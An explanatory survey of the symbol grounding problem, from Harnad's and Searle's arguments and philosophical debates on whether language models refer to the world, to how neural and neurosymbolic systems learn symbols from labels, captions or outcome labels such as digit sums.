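# Symbol grounding in neural networks and abductive learning

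## What it means to ground a symbol

Symbol grounding is the connection between a discrete symbol, such as the word "horse" or the numeral 7, and the things it stands for. The symbol grounding problem is to explain what could make that connection inside a machine, and what would make it the right one. The problem arises whenever a computer has to apply explicit rules to raw data, such as a traffic rule about red lights and pedestrians to the pixels from a camera. A neurosymbolic system uses a neural network to turn the pixels into symbols and a reasoning program to apply the rules to them. Abductive learning is one method of training such a system. It works back from a known outcome (the car should have stopped) to the symbols that would explain it, and trains the network on those symbols.

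### Tokens without meaning

Harnad (1990) gave the problem its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, starting from a definition of a symbol system. Such a system consists of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, and explicit rules for combining them. The rules depend only on the shapes of the tokens, and the whole system must allow a consistent interpretation, for instance as a description of objects and events. A thermostat is not a symbol system. People can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but no string of tokens inside it encodes that rule. A program for logical inference is a symbol system, but it makes no use of what its symbols mean. If we replace "horse" with "blick" everywhere in its rules and facts, it runs exactly as before.

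Harnad took his first illustration from the philosopher Searle (1980), who in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching characters by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass characters back. With good enough rules, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still understands none of them. Since he does everything a computer running those rules as a program would do, Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

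Some AI researchers replied that although the man does not understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) agrees with the critics that a system can understand Chinese even if the part that manipulates the symbols does not, but he thinks we still need to explain how.

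Harnad illustrates the problem with a person who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains every word in Chinese, so that each entry leads only to more characters. If the person already speaks another language, the task is very hard but perhaps possible, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar with the help of a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thought the task hopeless for a person with no first language, even with access to all of Chinese literature. A purely symbolic machine is in the same position as the person with no first language.

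The two illustrations support slightly different conclusions. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which applies the question to language models, notes that Searle was criticizing every kind of AI program, including neural networks, while Harnad was criticizing only purely symbolic ones. Harnad also thought the problem could be solved.

### Harnad's proposal

Harnad argued that attaching a camera to a symbol system leaves the difficult part undone, which is picking out from the camera's signal the objects that the symbols refer to. He split that work into two abilities, discrimination and identification. Discriminating means judging whether two inputs are the same or different, and how different. Identifying means giving one name to a whole class of inputs, and so telling a horse from a mule or a donkey.

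He proposed that a system needs only iconic representations for discrimination. These are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that a horse casts on the retina. Laying one copy over another shows how far they differ. The copies are useless for identification because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. Identification requires a categorical representation, a filtered copy that keeps only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things people might confuse with them. Evolution may supply a few of these filters, but most have to come from experience.

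Symbols enter as names for the filtered categories. A system that can reliably identify horses and stripes can combine their names into a third, "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes", and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. The new symbol inherits its grounding from the old ones, and Harnad argued that the rest of a language could be grounded in the same way.

Harnad gave neural networks the job of finding the right features. A network would receive the iconic copies along with feedback about their names, and would adjust its connections until it could tell the categories apart. He did not think networks could do everything, because in his view their internal states do not combine and recombine by a formal syntax, as "horse" and "stripes" do. He therefore wanted a hybrid, and later neurosymbolic systems divide the work much as he sketched in 1990. Most of them, however, have a separate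 symbolic module that works on the shapes of symbols alone. Harnad wanted no such module, since the sensory representations beneath the symbols were to constrain the reasoning too.

### Where the meaning comes from

If the network needs feedback about names, somebody has to provide it. Fifteen years after Harnad's paper, the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi made this their central objection to his proposal and seven others in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*. Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", an artificial agent may begin with sensors, computing power and learning procedures, but no meanings may be built in or supplied from outside by someone who already has them. They then imagined a robot built to Harnad's plan and asked where its category "quadruped animal" comes from. If the robot's networks learn from labelled examples, the category comes from whoever chose and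 labelled them. If the networks search unlabelled data for structure, their designers still build in biases and feature detectors, and a person still has to check whether the resulting groups make sense. Taddeo and Floridi found that all eight proposals presuppose some of the meaning they set out to explain.

This is hard to dispute as a description of how people train networks, but the condition itself is more doubtful. Müller argues that nothing could meet it. Using a symbol implies that one can use it rightly or wrongly, which implies a goal, and Floridi counts any built-in or supplied goal as a breach. Müller applies this argument to Floridi's own solution, a device that derives its symbols from its actions. Either the device has a goal and breaks the condition, or it is like a sunflower turning to the sun and has no meanings at all. The condition also seems to rule out the way animal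 species acquired their meanings, through inherited dispositions.

The AI researcher Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, reached the opposite conclusion by building robots. He considered a symbol grounded when there is a method, such as a classifier working on sensor data, for deciding whether the symbol's concept fits an object. By that standard the robot Shakey, which in the early 1970s obeyed commands to find and approach a pyramid, already had grounded symbols. But Steels did not accept Shakey as a solution, because its programmers had worked out what "pyramid" and "big" should mean. He also rejected learning from labelled examples, since people select the examples and supply the words. So far, he agrees with Taddeo and Floridi.

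His solution was a guessing game about colours. Two robots look at a set of colour samples. One silently picks a sample, finds a colour category that fits it and none of the others, and says its word for that category. The second robot looks up the word in its vocabulary and points to a sample. The robots start with no categories and no words. A robot that cannot tell its chosen sample from the rest creates a category around that colour, and a robot with no word for a category makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado". After a success, both robots strengthen the link they used between word and category, and after a failure they weaken it. In a population of 20 such agents, the words and categories converged until nearly every game succeeded.

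Müller objects that the programmers decided what counted as success. He is right, and anyone who holds to the strict condition will reject Steels's robots for that reason. The experiment does show that machines can settle on words and perceptual categories that work among themselves, with no human vocabulary to copy, but it doesn't show whether "wabado" means anything to a robot.

### Two questions under one name

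Part of this disagreement is about what "grounding" means. In *Grounding from an AI and Cognitive Science Lens* (2024), Bajaj, Parthasarathy and colleagues complain that the field has no consistent definition of the term. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) separates a narrow sense, reference to physical things, from a wider one that includes meaning for the agent itself. Müller distinguishes the easy problem of reproducing the behaviour and function of meaning in a machine from the hard problem of explaining how physical processes give rise to meaning. He ties the hard problem to consciousness and recommends working on the easy one.

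For machine learning, it is useful to ask separately whether a system's symbols mean anything to the system and whether it maps inputs to symbols as people intend. The answers can differ. A machine that sorts mail by postcode may read nearly every digit correctly, but we need not assume that a 7 means anything to it. The second question doesn't apply to the robots' "wabado", because no person intended anything by the word.

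The second question has an exact form. Call the neural network that maps raw inputs to symbols the perception model, and write $f$ for its mapping, so that $f(x)$ is the symbol it assigns to input $x$. (Many papers say "concept extractor" for the network and "concept" for the symbol.) Write $f^*$ for the mapping that people intend. The symbols are correctly grounded, in this sense, when

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ that occurs.}$$

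In practice, agreement is a matter of degree, and researchers measure it by symbol accuracy, the share of symbols that the perception model predicts correctly. The definition covers only inputs that occur, so a model that would misread sevens with a crossbar still counts as correct until such sevens appear. The model must also give each symbol the right name. If it separates all ten digits perfectly but swaps the names of 3 and 8, it is wrong about both.

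Because people supply $f^*$, this version of the problem drops Taddeo and Floridi's condition. Harnad allowed for this in a footnote, where he wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind and that engineers whose ungrounded symbols do the job have no reason to ask for more, though he expected grounding to improve robots and machine vision. Research on neurosymbolic systems focuses on the second question, which is less trivial than it looks. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) warn that people who write "red light" into a rule readily assume that the network's output of that name detects red lights, when it may track something else. People assume this because a name in ordinary logic programming means what the programmer wants it to mean.

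### Networks and rules

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer of the network forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function and hands the results to the next layer. A network that classifies digits ends with ten scores, $z_0$ to $z_9$, and a last step turns these into probabilities that are positive and add up to 1:

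$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_9}}$$

The symbol $f(x)$ is then the digit with the highest probability.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. For an image whose correct label is 7, the usual choice is $L = -\log p_7$. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the 7 a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives it 0.01. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient training changes all the weights $\theta$ by a small step in the opposite direction,

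$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this over many examples. The method depends on a loss that changes smoothly with the weights.

Logical rules lack this smoothness because a rule is a statement about symbols that is either true or false once every symbol has a value. In a simplified driving example that Marconato and colleagues use, the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A knowledge base is a collection of such rules. Together with some facts, it entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true whenever the rules and facts are all true. The driving rule and the fact "there is a red light" entail "stop", whether or not there is a pedestrian. Because there may be a pedestrian, "there is no red light" entails nothing about stopping, and "stop" does not entail "there is a red light". Someone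 who knows only that the car had to stop can list the facts that would explain it, an inference called abduction, but cannot deduce which of them held.

### The digit addition task

Most experiments in this field use some version of a small arithmetic task that Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in *DeepProbLog* (2018), which presented a programming language of the same name that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. Each training example consists of two images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and the sum of the two digits. For example, an image of a 4 and an image of a 5 come with the number 9, but with no labels for the individual digits. The digits are the symbols, and their sum is the outcome label, which is the only label observed.

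The knowledge base is a single rule, which *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) gives in this form:

`addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2`

In words, images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z is the sum of X2 and Y2. The `digit` part is a neural network that reads both images. Because the images share this perception model, a 4 gets the same label on the left as on the right. Sharing also makes learning easier, because the perception model has only ten classes to tell apart, whereas an ordinary network that goes straight from two images to one of the 19 possible sums has to handle 100 combinations of digits. In the 2019 experiments, the system with the rule learned faster than the ordinary network and ended up more accurate.

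Some sums reveal more about their digits than others. A sum of 0 can only come from 0 + 0, and 18 can only come from 9 + 9. A sum $s$ fits $s + 1$ ordered pairs of digits if it is at most 9, and $19 - s$ if it is larger. The 9 in the example is therefore the least informative label, since ten pairs produce it. MNIST includes the true label of every digit, but researchers withhold these labels during training and use them afterwards to measure symbol accuracy separately from outcome accuracy, the share of sums that the system gets right. A perception model that classifies the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6 still leads to the correct answer, 9. A wrong mapping that consistently produces correct sums is called a reasoning shortcut.

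## How neural networks attach symbols to what they perceive

A classifier gets from continuous numbers to discrete symbols in its last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers $h$, its representation, which we can picture as a point in a space with perhaps a hundred dimensions. For each digit $k$ the last layer has a list of weights $w_k$ and a number $b_k$, from which it computes the score

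$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k .$$

The network outputs 7 at every point where $z_7$ is the highest score. Those points form one region with flat boundaries, and inside the network the symbol 7 is only the name of that region. The ten regions together fill the space.

### Names from labelled examples

Labelled examples determine which images land in which region. For an image with label $y$, the gradient of the loss $-\log p_y$ with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k = y$, and $p_k$ otherwise. A training step therefore raises the score of the labelled digit and lowers the other nine, with the largest reductions for the wrong digits that the network had given the most probability. The same gradient passes back to the earlier layers, and updating them gradually moves the representations of sevens into the region for 7.

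The annotators alone decide which name goes with which region. If they had written "blick" on every 7, the network would have learned just as fast and could have ended with the same weights. Taddeo and Floridi reject learning from labels for this reason, but it is the most direct way to make a network's symbols agree with people's. Its main drawback is the cost of the labels.

Labels specify which images are sevens but not what makes them sevens. If every 7 in the training set were in blue ink, a network that assigned all blue images to the region for 7 would classify every training 7 correctly but fail on a 7 in black ink. Because the ten regions fill the whole space, the network would also label a picture of a shoe as a digit.

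### Codes without names

Vector quantisation produces discrete symbols with no labels at all. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) built it into a neural network in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. An encoder network turns an input $x$ into a vector $z$. A codebook holds $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$ of the same length, and the method replaces $z$ with the nearest of them:

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert, \qquad q = e_k .$$

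A decoder network then has to reconstruct the input from $q$. Suppose the codebook has two entries, $e_1 = (0, 0)$ and $e_2 = (1, 1)$, and the encoder produces $(0.8, 0.7)$. The squared distances are 1.13 and 0.13, so the symbol is 2 and the decoder receives $(1, 1)$. In practice, the encoder usually produces a grid of vectors for each image, and each vector gets its own code.

Gradient training breaks down at the replacement step. If $z$ moves a little, the nearest entry usually stays the same, so the derivative of $q$ with respect to $z$ is zero almost everywhere and the encoder gets no signal. The usual remedy is to treat the replacement, for the purpose of computing gradients, as if it had not happened. The gradient of the reconstruction error at $q$ goes to $z$ unchanged:

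$$\nabla_z L_{\text{rec}} := \nabla_q L_{\text{rec}} .$$

In the example, if the reconstruction would improve with a slightly smaller first coordinate than the 1 in $(1, 1)$, the encoder's weights change so as to reduce the 0.8. After enough such steps $z$ may cross into the territory of another entry. This gradient is an approximation, and it works only while $z$ stays fairly close to $q$. The full loss keeps them together:

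$$L = \lVert x - D(q) \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z] - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta \, \lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert^2 .$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, and $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. The reconstruction error trains the encoder and decoder, the middle term moves the chosen codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the last term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the encoder's output close to that entry.

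The codes have no names, and nobody supplies a link between them and things. If we swap entries 3 and 8 in the codebook, every reconstruction stays the same. Even if ten codes matched the ten digits one to one, there would be 10! = 3,628,800 ways to name them, all with the same loss. A person could name the codes by looking at some examples. A rule about sums could also eliminate most of these namings, since they would produce wrong sums.

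The ideal case is also unlikely. The loss rewards accurate pixels, so the network may well use separate codes for sevens with and without a crossbar, and a single code for fours and nines that look alike. Renaming the codes cannot separate two digits that share one.

### Pictures and captions

Captions offer a cheaper source of names than annotators, because the web already contains hundreds of millions of pictures with text beside them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used 400 million such pairs to train CLIP, a model from OpenAI, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network turns each picture into a vector $u$ and another turns each caption into a vector $v$, both scaled to length 1. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the similarity of picture $i$ and caption $j$ is $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$, where $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how sharply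 the model distinguishes near matches. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}} \right].$$

The left fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for picture $i$ from all the captions in the batch, and the right fraction is the probability of choosing the right picture for caption $i$ from all the pictures. This is ordinary classification, with the other pairs in the batch supplying the wrong answers. If all similarities are equal, the loss is $\log N$, about 10.4 for CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs. Training lowers the loss by making matching pictures and captions more similar and mismatched ones less similar.

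The resulting model can sort images into categories that nobody chose before training. To tell horses from zebras, we compute vectors for "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a zebra" and see which is closer to the picture's vector. Researchers can therefore get symbol labels from such pretrained models.

In contrastive training, the link between words and pictures comes from the people who paired them, and it is loose. A caption belongs to a whole picture, and nothing in the loss connects the word "horse" to the part that shows the horse. If most horses in the collection had riders, a model that tied the word to riders would do nearly as well as one that tied it to horses. Training also does little to make the model distinguish "a dog chasing a horse" from "a horse chasing a dog" unless both captions appear in the same batch. When two pictures in a batch both show a horse on a beach, the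 loss treats each caption as wrong for the other picture, though it may be true of both.

### The octopus

A basic language model learns without images, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. This raises the question of whether its words connect to anything but other words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided" on whether such models understand what they read and write. Bender and Koller gave the best-known argument that they do not in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020).

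Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages so well that it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. It handles small talk well, but Bender and Koller held that it would fail when the other castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has no idea what the words refer to.

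The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Training on text gives a system only linguistic form, that is, strings of words and the patterns among them.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. Form alone does not contain the information needed to work out that relation.

A system trained only on text therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. As a second illustration, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on English text and a large pile of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. We then show it a photograph and ask how many dogs are jumping. They admit that the test is absurdly unfair, and argue that this is because the training data lack what the model would need to answer.

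The prediction about the catapult was wrong, since language models answer such questions well. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, therefore uses a version of the story in which the castaway may never notice the switch. The argument still holds because its conclusion is about meaning, not performance, but it loses some of its support. Bender and Koller had claimed that the octopus could keep up the pretence only by memorising infinitely many replies. If that were true, fluent answers to new questions would have been a sign of meaning.

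Bender and Koller limited their claim that these systems receive only form, and it now covers fewer of them. They exempted models trained on reading comprehension tests, which mark how pieces of text relate. They also granted that unit tests in program code, which pair inputs with correct outputs, would partly ground a model able to interpret them. Developers now train their leading models on images, human ratings, and the results of running code the models write. For these models, the argument applies only to the text-prediction stage of training.

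One could also reject the idea that meaning needs anything outside language. On some theories, a word's meaning consists largely in its relations to other words, as "bachelor" relates to "unmarried" and "man", and language models capture such relations very well. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of related words, and something has to pick out the one that fits our world. They make a similar objection to three other things that researchers call grounding: links to sensory representations, shared understanding between speakers, and links to a database. Each of these connects one representation to another without explaining how any of them connects to the world. They are mainly concerned with reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, such as the word "Paris" and the city.

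### What text carries about the world

There is evidence against Bender and Koller's remaining claim, that text lacks the information to fix the relation. *The Vector Grounding Problem* cites experiments by Patel and Pavlick (2022) with GPT-3, a language model trained only on text. The experimenters prompted the model with some colour words and their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. GPT-3 then did well at producing codes for colour words that were not among the examples. It also learned to use words such as "left" and "north" in small grid worlds made of text characters, even after the experimenters rotated the worlds, which is hard to explain by memorised phrases.

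So the pattern of words in text mirrors some of the structure of colour and space. But the experimenters gave the model a few fixed points in the prompt, and it filled in the rest. Structure alone may not be enough to determine what words refer to when that structure is symmetrical. If we swapped "left" and "right" in every description of a symmetrical room, the relations among the words would stay the same, and only something outside the text could show which word meant which side. The unnamed codes of vector quantisation pose the same problem.

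Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the missing element in causes and history. They draw on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which an internal state is about whatever it has the function of tracking. The state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Carrying information does not explain how a representation can be wrong, so the state must also have a history of selection in which it persisted because it carried that information. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did. When one fires with no edge present, it fails at its function and so misrepresents. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also bases the standard of success on history. It follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who lists three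 processes that can set this standard: natural selection, contribution to the survival of a single organism or system, and learning from feedback.

The two philosophers argue that language models can meet the information condition because people who live in the world wrote the text the models are trained on. The chain connecting a model's words to the world is long, but so are many of the chains for human speakers. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any and rely on what others have told them, but they still refer to uranium.

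Their main evidence for the selection condition is fine-tuning on human preferences. People rank several answers to the same question by norms that include truthfulness. Developers train a second network to predict the rankings, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. This process preserves internal states that help produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The model can meet the condition and still make mistakes, because its states only need to have the function of getting things right.

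Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about whether text prediction alone can ground a model's symbols. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. The clearest case is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode the position on the board. When Nanda and colleagues (2023) altered those states to encode a piece as belonging to the other player, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Othello has a fixed set of pieces and strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the same thing only in limited parts of ordinary language.

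The weak point in this account is the role of the human raters. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that the argument works only if the model's functions concern particular things in the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* denies that they do. It argues that text prediction gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes a similar objection by comparing language models with frogs. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so natural selection tied the detector to flies themselves. A language model is instead shaped by the judgments of raters who read text, so its connection to the world depends on theirs.

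Borrowing is not a decisive objection, since the uranium case shows that people borrow reference too. The difficulty is to say which function the training selected. If most raters share a false belief about history, training favours a state that tracks their belief over one that tracks the facts, though both fit the ratings equally well on questions the raters get right. Frogs raise a version of the same problem. They snap at small pellets as well as flies, so it is hard to say whether evolution selected a detector of flies or of small dark moving things. The objection is weaker where a computer checks the answer, for instance by running a program against its tests, because the result then does not depend on a rater's belief.

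### Harnad on language models

Harnad rejects the whole approach. He replied to Coelho Mollo and Millière in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, commenting on their abstract after only skimming the paper. He holds that a word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the thing it names. Other words, such as "zebra", can inherit their grounding through definitions, and he and his colleagues found that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the rest in a dictionary. Blind people can learn so much about the visible world from what others tell them because they already have enough words grounded in their own experience. Harnad argues that a model trained only on text has no directly grounded words, so its words mean something only to its users. He thinks vectors don't change this, because computing with them is still the manipulation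 of arbitrary symbols by rule.

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits he is surprised by how well ChatGPT does without grounding. He suggests it does so well because language at that scale has helpful regularities of its own, which he calls benign "biases".

Coelho Mollo and Millière respond to the demand that a grounded system have senses and a body with a thought experiment in which implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its words would have rich links to sights and movements, yet the network would have no more direct contact with the world than a language model, because it too would learn only from records of human activity. This shows that sensory data and reference are different things. It is less effective against Harnad, who asks for the ability to recognise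 and handle objects, because a network that only predicts recordings has never handled any.

By the test in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, CLIP is a poor candidate for reference even though it is trained on pictures, because its training rewards only matching pictures with captions and nothing that depends further on how the world is. A language model that gives orders to a robot also gains nothing toward reference if its weights stay fixed whatever the robot does. The paper's position and Harnad's are closer on robots that learn from their own successes. A later post on the paper points to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training selects internal states because they help to choose actions that work. Harnad would also take such a machine seriously, but only if it could match human abilities over a lifetime.

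The same post raises the possibility that a model's internal states, if they do represent things, divide the world differently from how people do, because the model's training was so unlike a human life. This matters more for neurosymbolic systems than the dispute about reference, since a state could refer to something real and still not be the $f^*(x)$ that a rule's author had in mind.

### Looking inside trained models

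Experimenters can measure whether a trained model links a word to evidence of the thing it names, even if philosophers disagree about what counts as grounding. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, began with transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what is happening in the room. They gave each word two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech. To the model, "book" in a note and "book" in speech therefore started out as different as "book" and "horse", and it could connect them only by learning. They then trained small models from scratch to predict the next word.

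The test used 100 common nouns. The model read a short scene, such as a child asking for a new book, followed by the start of an utterance, such as "I love this", and the experimenters recorded the probability of "book" as the next word. They compared it with the probability when another noun, such as "toy", took the place of "book" in the scene. For a noun $v$, the measure is

$$G(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,u}\left[ \log \frac{P(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c,\, v_{\text{scene}})}{P(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c,\, u_{\text{scene}})} \right],$$

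an average over ten contexts $c$ and the 99 other nouns $u$. It is positive if the right object in the scene makes the word more likely.

$G$ rose steadily during training in Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It also rose in Mamba-2, a newer design that reads text in sequence, but hardly moved in LSTMs, an older sequential type. The team tested whether the effect came from how often the two forms of a word appeared near each other in the training text. These counts explained much of the difference between nouns early in training, but less later, while $G$ kept growing. Counts alone therefore don't explain the link, but it must still come from patterns in the training data, because the models had nothing else to learn from.

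To find the mechanism, Wu and colleagues examined the attention heads of a 12-layer Transformer, which carry information from earlier words to the current position. They identified "aggregate heads", for which at least 30% of the measured influence ran from the object in the scene to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. Most were in the middle layers. The team then switched off the aggregate heads and recorded the surprisal of the correct word, $-\log P$, which is higher when the model assigns the word a lower probability. As a control, they switched off the same number of other heads, chosen at random.

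They repeated the experiment with photographs and dialogues about them. A vision network that had never trained on text turned each photograph into vectors. An image generator painted over the relevant object for the mismatched cases. The threshold for an aggregate head here was 70% or 90%, and the table gives the results for 70%.

| Surprisal of the correct word | All heads on | Random heads off | Aggregate heads off |
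|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes in words, after 20,000 training steps | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |
| Scenes in photographs, after 300,000 steps | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |

When scenes were described in words, removing about seven aggregate heads roughly halved the probability of the correct word, while removing random heads had no effect. With photographs, removing random heads also had an effect, but removing aggregate heads had about three times as much. Aggregate heads therefore help the network get from the object to the word.

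Some versions are closer than others to grounding in Harnad's sense. In the first, the "scene" is a string of words, so the model links symbols to other symbols. Wu and colleagues call it a proxy and accept that one could describe it as a study of how models bind symbols together. The version with photographs comes closer to Harnad's proposal of names attached to filtered sensory input, though the models never act on anything. The team also found many heads of the same kind in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized model that takes images and text, but left systematic tests at that scale for later work.

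A positive $G$ also doesn't guarantee that the symbols are correct. Suppose a model confused cups with bottles, so that either one in the scene made the word "cup" equally likely. The comparison with "bottle" would then add nothing to the score for "cup", but the other 98 comparisons would still count, so the average would hardly show the confusion.

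## Learning symbols when only the outcome is labelled

A model that confuses cups with bottles needs more evidence to tell them apart. Labels for every object would provide it, but they take a lot of work to produce. Weak supervision instead combines a label for an outcome that depends on the symbols, which is easier to collect, with rules that connect the symbols to that outcome.

Each training example has an input $x$ with one or more parts $x_1, \dots, x_m$, such as two images. Each part $x_i$ has an unlabelled symbol $z_i$. (From here on, $z$ stands for symbols, no longer for a network's scores.) The knowledge base $K$ links the symbols $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ to an outcome label $y$. The perception model has to learn the symbols from pairs $(x, y)$ alone.

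### The candidate set

The outcome and the rules together narrow down what the symbols could be. The candidate set of an example contains every assignment of symbols that would explain its outcome label:

$$C(y) = \{\, z : K \text{ and } z \text{ together entail } y \,\}.$$

If the car had to stop, the driving rule allows three candidate assignments: only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. If the car was free to go, the only candidate is no pedestrian and no red light. The true assignment is always among the candidates as long as the rules and the outcome labels are correct.

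In digit addition, the candidate set ranges from one pair, for a sum of 0 or 18, to ten, for a sum of 9. If all digits are equally common, a sum with $n$ candidates turns up in $n$ out of 100 examples, so the average size of the candidate set is

$$\frac{2\,(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 9^2) + 10^2}{100} = 6.7 .$$

The sums that leave many candidates are also the most frequent, so the average example leaves more candidates than the roughly 5.3 given by dividing the 100 pairs evenly among the 19 sums.

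The unambiguous sums, 0 and 18, are rare but useful because they determine both digits. The 60,000 training images in MNIST make 30,000 pairs, of which about 300 add up to 0 and about 300 to 18. Each of these pairs is equivalent to two labelled examples of a 0 or a 9. Once the network recognises these two digits, it can work out the other digit in any pair that contains one of them, which is about 36% of all pairs. For example, if a pair adds up to 7 and one image is a 0, the other must be a 7. Because the same perception model classifies every image, what it learns from these pairs also helps it with pairs that contain neither a 0 nor a 9.

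In *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space*, Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues (2026) turn a similar idea into a procedure for removing candidates before training. A pair that adds up to 8 has nine candidates, and a pair that adds up to 2 has three. If the first images of the two pairs have very similar representations, they probably show the same digit, which must then be 0, 1 or 2. That cuts the nine candidates to three. But similar representations can be misleading. If the same image also resembled one from a pair that adds up to 16, its digit would also have to be at least 7, and no candidate would remain. The procedure therefore removes as many candidates as it can while leaving every example at least one.

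Some tasks have no anchors, such as one in *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) where the input is a completed Sudoku grid of 81 handwritten digits and the label records only whether the grid is valid. There are about $6.7 \times 10^{21}$ valid grids, and swapping two digits throughout a valid grid always produces another valid grid, so no example of this kind can determine the identity of any digit.

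Classifiers can learn even when the candidate set is large. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, trained digit classifiers on weighted sums, such as twice the first digit plus three times the second. When the weights were known, the classifiers exceeded 98% accuracy even with ten digits per example, which allow ten billion possible combinations.

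### Related kinds of supervision

Several older kinds of training also leave a set of possible labels for each example. In *A General Framework for Learning from Weak Supervision*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat all these sets as partial information about hidden labels and train on them with a single objective.

| Kind of training | What the learner receives | Example | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
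| Ordinary supervision | The symbol of every input | This image is a 7 | 1 |
| Semi-supervised learning | The symbols of some inputs and nothing about the rest | An unlabelled digit | 10 |
| Partial-label learning | A list of possible symbols for each input | This image is a 1 or a 7 | 2 |
| Multiple-instance learning | Whether a group has at least one positive member | At least one of these five scans shows a tumour | 31 |
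| Learning from label proportions | How many members of a group belong to each class | Two of these five scans show a tumour | 10 |
| Outcome labels with a knowledge base | The result of applying rules to the symbols | These two digits add up to 9 | 10 |

Semi-supervised learning needs some fully labelled examples. When only the outcomes are labelled, there may be no symbol labels at all, but every example carries some information.

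Partial-label learning is the closest relative, and it is the same as the outcome-label setting when each example has a single input. With two inputs, the candidates also limit which labels can occur together. If two digits add up to 2, each could be 0, 1 or 2, but only three of the nine combinations are possible. Guarantees for partial-label learning also usually assume that no wrong label accompanies the right one every time, so that enough examples will rule out every wrong label. Wang and colleagues point out that fixed rules can violate this assumption. Whenever a car stops for a pedestrian, "red light and no pedestrian" is also a candidate, so more such examples won't rule it out.

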